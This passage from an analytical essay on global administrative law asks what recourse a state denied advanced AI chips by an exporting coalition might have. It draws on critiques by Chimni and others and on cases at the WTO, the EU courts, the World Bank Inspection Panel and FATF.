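Chimni nevertheless welcomes GAL as "a very limited tool of resistance and change", and looks to India to see when such tools work. Most Indians cannot in practice take officials to court, so their position is much like that of people who want to challenge an international body. Information has sometimes helped them more than courts have. In the village of Janawad in Rajasthan, a wall displayed what officials had spent on public works. Prompted by this, residents protested in 2001 and exposed spending of about seven million rupees on fraudulent or non-existent works, which a government investigation later confirmed. In Delhi in 2005, residents' associations complained that the city had raised electricity prices by ten per cent without openness or participation, and the government withdrew the increase. In both places, people had organised to use the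 information or to demand a say.

The UN refugee agency is Chimni's more hopeful international case. It received about 66,000 individual claims for refugee status in 2001, more than the United States, and a mistaken refusal could expose someone to torture. In 2004 a group of NGOs complained that the agency used secret evidence and untrained interpreters, gave rejected applicants no reasons, and had no independent appeals. The agency published new procedural standards the following year. The NGOs welcomed its recognition of legal aid and of the need to explain rejections, but the agency had made too little progress on secret evidence and independent appeals.

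Chimni thinks GAL can achieve the most in a field like this, where the substantive law already protects human rights. A rejected refugee who receives reasons can compare them with that law and show where the agency went wrong. N would have much less law to compare the coalition's reasons with, because general international law gives it no clear right to buy chips. Chimni's other conditions include money and technical help for poorer states, a global convention on access to information, and active social movements. N's government could provide some of the organisation that villagers lack, but not the missing right to buy chips.

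Kingsbury and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They called the charge that global institutions are imperial "certainly plausible", and accepted that most proposals at the time would make those institutions more accountable to Northern states, populations and businesses. They suggested that more effective participation by developing countries might be more urgent than another channel of influence for the affluent. They expected defenders of GAL to say that better accountability could eventually empower people whom institutions now exclude, and critics to answer that small improvements would stabilise an order that needs radical change. They thought both sides of this old dispute between reformers and revolutionaries were probably right in some way.

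Kingsbury replies more firmly in a 2020 paper, while conceding that global administrative law (GAL) both softened and legitimised the security measures adopted after the September 2001 attacks. Kingsbury argues that whether GAL's mechanisms are window-dressing or useful tools depends partly on struggles in particular cases, and does not think GAL displaces any other promising strategy. If so, people can take small gains now without giving up on larger reforms. This is persuasive as long as the gains do not reduce the pressure for those reforms, which the critics doubt.

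The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Kingsbury reports that Chimni's 2017 book calls GAL only a partial approach to international law but includes adherence to GAL among its aims for reformed institutions. GAL has also had supporters in developing countries. Trevor Manuel, South Africa's finance minister, who had represented the country at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, told a conference in 2008 that GAL was "an idea whose time has come". His endorsement counts against the idea that only the powerful want GAL, though it does not prove that GAL helps poor countries.

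### What the word "administrative" may hide

A name can have political effects. Marks (2005), in *Naming Global Administrative Law*, recalls how people in the 1960s and 1970s insisted on the word "disappearance" for the abduction, secret detention, torture and murder then occurring in parts of Latin America. The name turned what had seemed unconnected private tragedies into a public issue and brought people together to demand investigations. "Global administrative law" might likewise help a banned athlete and a rejected refugee see that they have similar complaints.

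But calling a decision "administrative" can also hide its effect on who holds power. In everyday use, administration means carrying out a policy that someone else has set. When a committee of the coalition decides which states may have advanced chips, it is distributing power among states. If everyone calls this administration, N may end up arguing about whether officials applied the criteria correctly, while nobody discusses what entitled the coalition to set them. Kingsbury treats a similar doubt about the word "global" as a perennial question, asking whether the word does more than put "a veneer of legitimacy" over huge differences in power.

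The label can also help N, because much of what GAL scholars study is obscure and draws little political attention. Calling a committee's work administration implies that the committee exercises public power and should justify itself. The effect probably depends on what people called the work before. If the coalition describes its committee as technical cooperation among experts, N gains by calling it an administrative body. If N's allies already see the export bar as power politics, the administrative label may make it seem more routine than it is.

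### Western principles and well-funded users

Harlow (2006), in *The Quest for Principles and Values*, asks where principles for a global administrative law could come from. Possible sources include the procedural principles of national administrative law and the rule-of-law values that supporters of free trade promote. Harlow doubts that such principles are universal, and fears that adopting them would export Western law and favour litigants with money.

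Kingsbury and colleagues admit that their models come from Europe and America and are closely connected with the liberal state. Applying them globally could impose a liberal order on societies that organise themselves differently, especially in Asia and Africa. They reply that some of GAL's aims, such as protecting the rights of states, do not depend on liberal values. They add that different traditions might support similar institutions for different reasons, but they leave open how far this is possible.

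The Western origin of these principles is a poor reason for the coalition to refuse N a hearing, since N is asking for one. The objection would be stronger if the coalition made N adopt Western-style procedures at home before buying chips, because N would then have to accept the coalition's ideas about government in order to trade.

The concern about money is better supported by evidence. According to Kingsbury, pharmaceutical companies successfully pushed for extensive GAL procedures in the 1994 agreement on intellectual property and the later Trans-Pacific Partnership, in order to strengthen protection for their products and constrain governments and some competitors. Investment treaties give companies similar opportunities. Kingsbury and colleagues mention two claims by foreign companies against the governments of developing countries. An investor successfully claimed that Mexican environmental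 regulations amounted to expropriation, and a multinational water company brought a claim against Bolivia for cancelling its franchise.

Environmental campaigners have also promoted procedural duties, as with the Aarhus Convention, so these procedures do not always favour business. But they do favour whoever can afford to use them, unless someone pays for the others to take part. In N's case, the best-funded participant at a hearing might be a chip-maker that wants to sell to N. Its lawyers would help N while the company's interests matched N's, but the company might settle for permission to sell a less advanced chip that earned it nearly as much.

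### Whose administration it is

Krisch helped to write the programme's framing article. But a year later, *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law* (Krisch, 2006) argued that administrative law mechanisms face a basic difficulty because people disagree about whom global bodies should answer to. Some would put national publics first, some the community of states, and some individuals everywhere. Courts, parliaments and international bodies therefore make competing demands on the same institution, and they accommodate each other in practice without deciding who has the final word.

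Krisch prefers this disorder to a constitution that would settle the question. A federal division of powers between levels could cause friction, and joint government by the main groups would be hard to run. Each of the competing publics has only a weak claim to speak for everyone, so none deserves primacy. People also disagree about how large their political community should be, and leaving the question open respects their equal right to take part in answering it. In the later essay *The Case for Pluralism in Postnational Law*, Krisch concedes that pluralism has difficulties and may not be better in every respect, but argues that it probably suits people's divided loyalties better.

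This partly answers Chimni, because under pluralism the powerful cannot permanently settle whom an institution serves. A national court could refuse to defer to the coalition, and N could look for a court that would. But pluralism can also help the powerful, who, Kingsbury observes, have sometimes avoided GAL procedures by moving to another institution, making informal arrangements or acting alone. The coalition could do all of these things, while N has few alternatives if a sympathetic court's ruling is ignored. Leaving open whom the institution serves will therefore help N only if some of the bodies that take its side control something the coalition needs.

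### Procedure and larger political ideals

Administrative procedure appeals to people with very different politics because it seems to be only a tool. Rached (2014), in *Doomed aspiration of pure instrumentality*, argues that global administrative law, which is mainly concerned with due process, cannot remain only a tool. Unless it also engages with larger political ideals, even controversial ones, Rached argues that it will be easy to manipulate and therefore an unreliable cause to support.

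Rached's earlier work distinguishes four functions of accountability, and the distinction explains how manipulation might occur. The constitutional function limits power, the democratic function recognises and responds to those with a legitimate stake, the epistemic function helps an institution make good decisions, and the populist function encourages people to accept and obey the institution. A procedure can perform some of these functions without the others. For example, the coalition might learn from a hearing how N's hospitals use chips, and the hearing might make N less inclined to tolerate smuggling. The coalition would then be better informed and find its rule easier to enforce, but it would have no less power over N.

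Kingsbury's idea of publicness partly addresses this objection, because its standards cover the substance of decisions as well as the procedure. But those standards do not include a fair distribution of wealth or power between states, the ideal most relevant to Chimni's complaint.

GAL's defenders have a practical reason for setting democracy aside for now, since N could end up with nothing if it refused a hearing until it had equal standing. This is a good argument for seeking a hearing first, but it does not answer Rached's point about how to judge the result. We still need some political ideal to say whether the hearing made the coalition fairer or only more effective.

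### A hearing on the chip refusal

Suppose the coalition's committee tells N why it plans to refuse an order for chips, hears N's response and then publishes its decision with reasons. Even if N loses, it can use those reasons later. If the committee cites weak security at N's data centres and then approves an order from an ally with weaker security, N can quote the published reasons to other states, the press or a court. Without them, N would find the inconsistency harder to prove.

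But if N attends the hearing, it might appear to accept the committee's authority, and it would have to disclose details of its computing facilities to governments that may be its rivals. If the treaty itself bars N by name, the committee has nothing to decide, and the hearing can only make the result look more legitimate. N should attend only if the committee has real discretion, and should state in writing that it still objects to the bar. It should also ask to be heard when the coalition sets or revises the criteria, because it could then influence the rule itself.

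A successful hearing could also cause problems for N. The committee might exempt N's hospitals and keep the bar for everyone else. Patients would benefit, and it would be hard to tell them to wait for a fairer world order. But N would lose its most sympathetic example, and the coalition could defend the rest of the bar more easily. Chimni's critics and supporters could both cite this outcome as evidence for their view.

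Records of the coalition's decisions could help settle the matter. The programme's case would be stronger if the committee reversed or narrowed refusals for states without powerful allies, or changed its criteria after hearing them. If refusals instead continued at the same rate and for the same standard reasons, while courts and other governments deferred more readily to the coalition, that would strengthen Chimni's case. The rate of reversals alone could mislead, because officials who expect a hearing may approve deserving orders beforehand. A better test would compare decisions from before and after hearings began, and check whether states with similar safety records got similar answers.

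It would be harder to discover whether hearings delay larger changes, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. One sign of delay would be that excluded states stopped challenging the export bar itself and argued only about individual orders. The Delhi protests suggest that taking part need not make people passive. The city already had a scheme to involve residents in government, which had won a United Nations award that same year, and residents still protested when the city raised electricity prices.

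## When outsiders have won legal review

If the coalition gave State N a hearing and still refused it chips, N would want an independent review of the refusal. Such review is one of the few forms of accountability that Stewart's definition leaves to outsiders. Outsiders have won reviews against the United States, the European Union and the World Bank. One hypothesis is that each winner already held a right in some legal order that bound the decision-maker. If so, N's prospects depend more on whether it can find such a right than on how badly the coalition has treated it.

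### Shrimp exporters at the WTO

In May 1996 the United States began to enforce worldwide a ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They had no say in the American certification process, but as WTO members they could bring a case against another member. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, stressed in its 1998 ruling that only members can start or join a dispute. Environmental groups had sent briefs to the panel that first heard the case, and the Appellate Body held that a panel may consider such briefs but has no duty to. A state outside the WTO could therefore at most submit a brief that the panel was free to ignore.

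The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade. But a WTO member may not apply such a restriction in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, and the United States had discriminated in both ways. It required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme it imposed on its own trawlers, and it turned away shrimp caught with approved turtle-safe equipment if they came from an uncertified country's waters. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with states in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants. It also gave fourteen countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to equip their boats, but gave all others about four months.

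The procedure was just as bad, because officials decided on certification through their own inquiries and gave applicants no formal chance to answer the case against them. They issued no written reasons and allowed no appeal, and a rejected country found out only by noticing its absence from the published list. The Appellate Body reasoned that a state relying on an exception suspends other members' treaty rights, so it must follow due process rigorously. It also cited an article of the main trade agreement that sets minimum standards of fairness for administering trade rules. The exporters therefore got their hearing because of rights they already held by treaty. If N did not belong to the WTO, it would have no such rights for the coalition's members to suspend.

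The Appellate Body recommended only that the WTO's members ask the United States to bring the measure into line with its obligations. It did not order the United States to admit any shrimp, and WTO rulings do not normally compensate exporters for past losses.

The United States kept the ban but changed its way of applying it. It offered to negotiate with the Asian exporters and agreed to certify programmes that were comparable in effectiveness to its own. Malaysia argued that this was not enough without a concluded agreement. The Appellate Body rejected that argument in its compliance ruling, the WTO's *United States* (2001), because the United States had made serious efforts in good faith. The journalist Raghavan (1998), in *Shrimp-Turtle Ruling Against US of No Benefit to South*, dismissed the original ruling's value to developing countries on the day it came out. This goes a little too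 far, since a country with its own way of protecting turtles could now ask US officials to judge it by results, although those officials still made the decision.

### A blacklisted businessman in the European courts

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. The European Union did so through a regulation that applied directly in all its member states. The committee did not show Kadi its evidence, and he could not appeal to an independent body.

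Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU institutions that had adopted the regulation. The EU treaties allow anyone, of any nationality, to challenge an EU act that concerns them directly and individually. A lower court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review the regulation, because doing so would amount to reviewing the Security Council's decision. The European Court of Justice overruled it in 2008. The court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, and that judging the EU's regulation did not mean judging the Security Council's resolution. The EU had denied Kadi a hearing and effective judicial review, and had unjustifiably restricted his right to property.

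The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his comments and kept his assets frozen. Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice confirmed the result in July 2013. It held that at least one of the stated reasons had to be specific enough and supported by evidence, and that none of the reasons for listing Kadi met that test.

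The UN committee had already removed Kadi's name in October 2012, so the final judgment came too late to matter much to him. He had spent eleven years on the list, four of them after his first victory in the highest EU court. After that victory he got a hearing, but the EU reached the same decision, as critics of procedural rights would expect. In the second case, the judges went further and examined whether the allegations had any support. If N could obtain only one kind of review, it should prefer the kind that tests the evidence.

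The litigation forced European governments to choose between disobeying the Security Council and their own courts, and other states worried that the sanctions would break down. The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person concerned and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee decides unanimously to keep it or a committee member refers the matter to the full Council. Kadi was removed from the list through this process.

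By 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases that had gone through the full process (United Nations, 2024). It granted 71 requests and refused 31, removing 66 individuals and 28 entities from the list. A success rate of about 70 per cent is high for any kind of review, and it suggests that the list contained many names the committee could not defend once someone independent examined them. The rate covers only those who applied, so we can infer little from it about those who did not apply because they did not know how or expected to fail.

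The Ombudsperson is not a court. It depends on governments to share secret evidence, and the Council can overrule its recommendations. The office also covers only the list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State group, so people listed under the Council's other sanctions programmes cannot use it. Even so, Kadi's challenge under EU law helped to create a procedure that is open to people with no connection to Europe.

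### Villagers at the World Bank

Both of those cases involved courts or similar bodies. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, by contrast, has three members and cannot give binding orders. The Bank's board created it in 1993 after protests over dams on India's Narmada River. In *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (IPS, 2026), the legal scholars Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, who both helped set up the Panel, call it the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation.

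People can complain to the Panel that a project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own policies, for example on resettlement or consultation. The Panel does not apply international law in general, and it cannot criticise a policy for being too weak. Under its founding resolution, a complaint must come from a group of people in the borrower's territory. Villagers just across the border from a dam could suffer the same flood and have no right to complain. If the coalition copied this restriction, it would prevent N's residents from complaining, because the risk to them comes from projects in other countries.

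The Panel's caseload has never been large. By its 25th anniversary, it had received 128 complaints and investigated 36 of them, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. Bradlow and Hunter report that by May 2026 it had received 186 complaints, from projects in 56 countries. In the 2025 financial year, the Panel handled eight new requests and registered six, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

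The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) gives some reasons for the low numbers. Borrowers do not have to tell people that the Inspection Panel exists, and many villagers do not know that the Bank is paying for the project. The task force found the Panel's rules for admitting complaints more complicated and restrictive than those of similar banks. The Panel also needs the board's approval to investigate, and complainants cannot force the board to give it. In April 2026, the Panel announced that the board had approved its recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest emissions project in Indonesia.

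If the Panel finds that staff broke a policy, management must respond with a plan. The Panel has no mandate to recommend what the plan should contain, and it can check only under certain conditions whether management has carried it out. Some complaints have still had large effects. Bretton Woods Project's *New book examines key Bank accountability mechanism* (2003) lists the cancellation of the Arun dam in Nepal and of a poverty project in western China, and higher compensation for people affected by a power plant at Singrauli in India. These cases are early and famous, so they do not show what usually happens.

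*Accountability in action or inaction?*, a 2025 study by Accountability Counsel, an advocacy group that supports complainants, gives a better idea of the usual result. It covers all 2,270 complaints made through 2022 to sixteen complaint bodies at development banks and similar lenders. Only 15 per cent of closed complaints led to any identifiable commitment by the lender or its client, and 10 per cent led to a completed one. Among complaints that the bodies accepted as eligible, 46 per cent led to a commitment and 31 per cent to a completed one. Getting a complaint accepted is therefore a major obstacle, but most accepted complaints also led to no completed commitment. The group coded commitments from public documents, so it may have missed some confidential settlements, but a completed commitment might cover only a small part of the harm. In interviews about 25 complaints, the researchers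 also heard of threats and retaliation against complainants.

A complaint might also affect projects the complainants never hear of, by making the Bank more careful about lending. Buntaine (2015), in *Accountability in Global Governance*, tested this with the Inspection Panel and found that civil society complaints changed the Bank's lending when they helped powerful states oversee it. The villagers supply information that the states can back with the threat of a sanction. This fits Grant and Keohane's view that account holders need power of their own, except that they can sometimes rely on a powerful state's power instead. They can do so only while their aims match that state's. N could not expect such help with a complaint about an export bar, because the powerful members want the bar.

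A similar pattern appears in which institutions adopt complaints procedures. Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable* (2025) covers 52 international institutions from 1960 to 2018. Institutions were more likely to adopt complaints procedures, transparency policies and similar mechanisms when many international NGOs worked in their field. NGOs based in the five most powerful member states accounted for about half of this relationship. The relationship was stronger where member states found the institution's work hard to monitor, as with projects in remote places. The World Bank has strong versions of nearly all these mechanisms, the International Monetary Fund has no complaints procedure, and the WTO has neither a complaints procedure nor an evaluation office. The study controlled for stable differences between institutions, which makes its result more convincing than a comparison of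 these three. The result suggests that N's best hope of a complaints body may be campaigners inside the coalition's strongest members.

In June 2026, the World Bank (2026) announced that its boards had approved merging the Panel with a separate dispute resolution service and the ombudsman for the Bank's private-sector arms. A single director general will lead the new body, which will report to the boards and not to management. The Bank promised that the new rules would not weaken existing protections. The current bodies continue to work in the meantime.

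Critics remain worried because the boards approved the merger before anyone had written those rules. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German NGO Urgewald complains that the task force's final report became public only after the vote. More than 50 civil society groups have asked the board to confirm that they will have a part in choosing the new head. Bradlow and Hunter had argued for keeping a three-person panel for investigations because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. The dispute illustrates a weakness in giving outsiders access to review through an institution's own resolution, which the institution can rewrite.

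### Footholds and immunity

The shrimp exporters relied on WTO membership, Kadi on the EU's rule about who may sue, and the villagers on the Bank's own policies. Each was outside the body that made the decision but had a right under a legal order that bound that body. Part of this pattern is true by definition, because nobody can win before a court that has no power to hear their case. The hypothesis is more informative when applied to people who had a serious grievance but no such right.

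Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in 1995 sued the UN in the Netherlands for failing to protect the town. The Dutch courts refused to hear the claim because the UN is immune. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, even though the relatives had no other way to claim against the UN. In *Waite and Kennedy* the court had considered whether the claimants had another remedy, but it now held that the lack of one did not automatically defeat immunity. Courts may therefore be unable to hear claims against an organisation acting under the Security Council's authority, however grave the harm.

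American courts have narrowed the immunity of some international organisations, but with little benefit so far to the people who sued. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the World Bank's private lending arm over a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The Bank's private-sector ombudsman had already found fault with the lender, but the villagers had received no remedy. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost because the lower courts decided that their claim was based on conduct in India.

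An outsider will often do better to sue whoever carries out a decision, as Kadi did. In N's case that would probably be a member's export-control office, which answers to national courts. How much this helps depends on the country. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules under which American courts review federal agencies, so a foreign hospital would have few grounds to contest a refusal there.

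### China's complaint about chip controls

The existing dispute closest to N's complaint of denial began on 12 December 2022, when China asked the United States for consultations at the WTO over American restrictions on advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. Consultations are the compulsory first stage. If they fail, the complainant can ask for a panel to judge the case. China can use this process because it and the United States are both WTO members, but N may have no comparable basis for a complaint.

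China's main claims are the ones N would want to make. One is that the United States treats exports to China worse than exports to other members. Another relies on the rule against most export bans, and a third on the duty to administer trade rules fairly, the same duty that helped the shrimp exporters. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. In its reply to Taiwan, the Office of the US Trade Representative noted that a member may join only if the country facing the complaint accepts that the member has a substantial trade interest. It also reserved the US position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

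Very little has happened since. In January 2026, USTR's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still listed it as pending. The page contained only the two replies from February 2023 and showed no sign of a panel. China may have wanted a complaint on the record but decided that a ruling was not worth pursuing.

The law on security is one reason for doubt. The main trade agreement lets a member take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" let the state invoking the exception decide for itself whether the exception applies.

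WTO panels have held that they can review a state's claim that national security excuses a breach of WTO rules. The first ruling, in 2019, concerned Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel decided that it could judge whether an emergency existed. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency. In 2020, another panel accepted that a crisis in the Gulf allowed Saudi Arabia to keep Qatari companies from using Saudi lawyers, but it found no plausible connection between the crisis and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

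In December 2022, three days before China filed its chip complaint, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs. They did not accept that conditions in the world steel market amounted to an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel ruled that American concerns about freedoms in Hong Kong were not grave enough to justify requiring Hong Kong goods to carry a "China" label.

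These rulings would give China an arguable case. Political tension alone is evidently not an emergency, and a panel would ask whether each restriction could plausibly protect security. But the exception fits chips better than steel or labels. The same processor can train a medical model or a weapons system, so the United States could argue that it is restricting indirect supplies to the Chinese military, which would not require it to prove an emergency. A coalition could use the same argument against N, though it would be weaker if N had a small army and had offered to let inspectors into its data centres.

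Even a favorable ruling might never take effect. A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling by appealing to a body with no members, as the United States did with the steel and Hong Kong reports. China, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration instead of these appeals, but the United States has not joined them.

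China has had more success by bargaining. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as part of a truce in which China relaxed its controls on rare earth minerals. This constraint on the United States came from negotiation, and it gave China no right to the same treatment later. China's WTO complaint shows that a legal basis for a challenge can be necessary but far from sufficient. China is a powerful member with standing, a relevant treaty and helpful precedents, yet it has gone almost four years without a ruling. N should assume that it would do no better at the WTO, whether or not it was a member.

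### Non-members before the EU courts

Two cases in the EU courts come closer to N's position, because the claimants did not belong to the legal order in which they sued. In 2017 the EU banned exports to Venezuela of arms, equipment for internal repression and technology for monitoring communications. Venezuela asked the EU courts to annul the ban. A lower court dismissed the claim without examining its substance, but in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a foreign state counts as a "legal person" and may challenge an EU act that directly affects it. The Court added that the EU's commitment to the rule of law does not depend on the other state offering the same in return.

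If the coalition's export bar took the form of an EU regulation, N could therefore probably challenge it in court, but it might still lose. In 2023 the lower court rejected Venezuela's claim on its merits and held, among other things, that the EU had not needed to hear Venezuela before adopting a general measure of foreign policy. The court's reasoning resembles Justice Holmes's reasoning about taxpayers and has the same weakness when applied to outsiders.

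The Front Polisario, the independence movement of Western Sahara, won its legal challenge over the EU's trade and fishing agreements with Morocco. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, and the EU had extended the agreements to cover it. In October 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the EU decisions that had approved the extension. It relied on the right to self-determination and on the principle that a treaty cannot affect a third party without its consent, which it found the people of Western Sahara had not given. The court left the trade arrangement in force for another twelve months. As that period ended, the EU and Morocco agreed revised terms that kept the tariff preferences for goods from the territory.

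This victory requires a change to the hypothesis. The Front Polisario did need a foothold, since it could sue only because EU law lets outsiders do so. But it won under general international law, whose protection did not depend on its having joined anything. An outsider may therefore need only a way into court if general international law supports its claim. That law mostly does not support N's complaint of denial. As in *Shrimp/Turtle*, the losing side then changed the terms and continued the policy.

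The evidence does not include a case in which a state in Venezuela's position persuaded a court to strike down an export ban that the other side defended on security grounds, and then obtained the goods or at least a different decision. A win on procedure alone would be weaker evidence, since Kadi's assets stayed frozen after the first *Kadi* judgment. It would also matter whether the court had power over the strongest exporters. An EU judgment would bind the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, but not an American chip designer.

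N's complaint of exposure needs a different test, because its best argument is the general duty to prevent serious harm to other states. The International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and several of the most powerful states have not. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought claims against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. The cases could proceed only against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three, holding that the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed when it filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. If a similar claim about a dangerous technology reached the merits, N would learn whether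 a state can obtain a ruling on a risk before the harm occurs.

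## What hearings and reasons change for those without a vote

Most outsiders will have no tribunal that can hear their case. State N may have to rely on what the coalition publishes, the comments it accepts and the reasons it gives. Officials whom nobody can overrule may still change a decision after reading a good argument, or they may disregard the argument. Much of the evidence on which of these happens comes from financial regulation, where two bodies with restricted membership, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee, make decisions that affect nearly every country.

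### Administrative law without a court

Stewart argues that disclosure, comment and reasons achieve much more together than separately. When a body publishes a draft and the evidence for it, outsiders can point to specific mistakes. Their comments go on the record, and a body that has to explain its decision has a strong incentive to answer them. Outsiders can compare the explanation with the body's charter, their own evidence and the reasons the body gave in earlier cases.

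Stewart also explains why a global body might follow these practices even when no court will review its reasons. Such bodies usually need regulators, firms and other organisations to adopt their standards, and these are more willing to adopt a standard if the body made it openly and explained it. Stewart regards their choice as an informal kind of review. The three practices could therefore form a system of administrative law without any court, though they would still not amount to accountability. Nineteenth-century officials in the United States set a partial precedent by developing regular procedures when courts seldom reviewed their work. Stewart expects many administrative lawyers to find the idea heretical, because judicial review came first and procedural duties developed later, largely to support it.

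Like Kingsbury's idea of publicness, this argument works only where a body needs others to cooperate willingly. The coalition may need that cooperation for its safety standards, but it can enforce the export bar with its own customs officers and a few chip firms. Informal review would therefore put less pressure on the coalition over N's complaint of denial.

Stewart acknowledges other weaknesses. A body can publish so much undigested material that nobody can use it. Security bodies often avoid giving reasons to stay free to bargain, and openness can make compromises harder to reach. Stewart agrees with critics that money helps people use these procedures, but concludes from domestic experience that weak groups generally do better with them than when powerful interests settle matters informally.

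Zaring (2014), in *Response to Richard Stewart, “Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance”*, is more doubtful. In domestic regulation, such procedures often just give the regulated industry a chance to comment on its regulators' plans. Airline passengers show little interest in rules on building aircraft, and may not need to if the aircraft are safe. Zaring worries that procedures for people who don't want to take part could slow useful cooperation. The warning is fair for technical standards, but it does not apply to N, which would certainly use a hearing.

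### How a country gets onto the FATF's lists

The rich countries of the G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, and most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply its standards. A country can therefore be part of the wider network but have no vote in FATF's plenary, which decides whom to list. Under the procedures that FATF issued in October 2024, a listing goes through these steps:

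1. Experts, mostly from other governments, compare the country's laws with FATF's forty recommendations and judge how well its system works in practice on eleven outcomes.
2. Poor results send the country to a review group. One trigger is a failing grade on fifteen or more recommendations, and another is the lowest rating on six or more outcomes. Any delegation can also nominate a country that it considers a serious risk.
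3. The group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits).
4. The country usually has a year to improve. A regional subgroup of reviewers then reports on its progress.
5. If important problems remain, the subgroup draws up a plan with deadlines and FATF asks the government for a high-level commitment to it. When the plenary adopts the plan, FATF publicly names the country. This is the "grey list".
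6. If the government refuses to commit or makes too little progress, FATF can ask its members to have their banks examine dealings with the country more closely. It can later call for countermeasures.
7. To leave the grey list, the country must complete its plan and receive a visit from at least five reviewers, who check that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

A country that joins neither FATF nor a regional body is subject to review for that reason alone. FATF treats staying out as a possible sign that the government is not committed to the standards. An AI coalition could adopt the same rule, and N would then face an assessment for declining to join.

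The country under review can respond at several points. FATF offers it a face-to-face meeting with the subgroup before each plenary. The subgroup must consult it when revising the plan, and if the reviewers disagree among themselves, the country can add written comments to the paper that goes to the full review group. These are substantial opportunities for a body with no founding treaty to offer. But a country without a seat cannot block the plenary's decision, and no independent tribunal can correct the plenary's mistakes.

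The FATF plenary decides by consensus, and if it cannot agree, the existing position stands. This protects a country that is not yet listed, but it can keep a listed country on the list when its reviewers disagree about its progress. Allies in the plenary may also matter more than arguments. When the United States nominated Pakistan in 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first resisted. China and Saudi Arabia then gave way, Turkey could not stop the listing alone, and Pakistan stayed on the grey list until 2022. However, an alliance with the strongest member does not guarantee that a country will avoid listing. In October 2021 FATF grey-listed Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States.

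### Whether a country's response changes the result

On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). A country leaves the list by carrying out the plan, so removals show that governments complied, not that they persuaded anyone. A hearing lets a government prove that it has passed a law or trained its prosecutors, which is different from persuading FATF that the demand was unreasonable.

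Public records cannot show how often governments manage that. An earlier version of FATF's procedures keeps all discussions, drafts and submissions from the country confidential unless both FATF and the country agree to release them. The public sees only the final statement. In June 2026, for example, FATF told Bolivia to supervise estate agents and lawyers according to risk and to increase investigations and prosecutions for money laundering. Such reasons help a government work out what to do next. They do not explain why another country with similar faults was not listed, which is what N would most want to know about the coalition's decisions.

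Outsiders' complaints have more clearly affected FATF's general rules. Of the 65 jurisdictions it listed between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7 and most were in the developing world. In October 2024, FATF (2024) announced new criteria to relieve the pressure on the least developed countries. It raised the financial threshold from $5 billion to $10 billion, made all its own members a priority whatever their size, and gave the poorest countries two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in its new round of evaluations. The effect will take several years to appear, since each country must go through an evaluation and an observation period first.

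FATF's procedures are less generous to least developed countries than its announcement. FATF announced that it would not prioritise a least developed country above the threshold unless members agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, such a country escapes priority only if the review group reaches a consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. The procedures therefore imply that a country faces review if members disagree, although the announcement implied that it would be spared. The current edition of the procedures, FATF (2022), which includes amendments from June 2026, still lists support for low-capacity countries among its aims.

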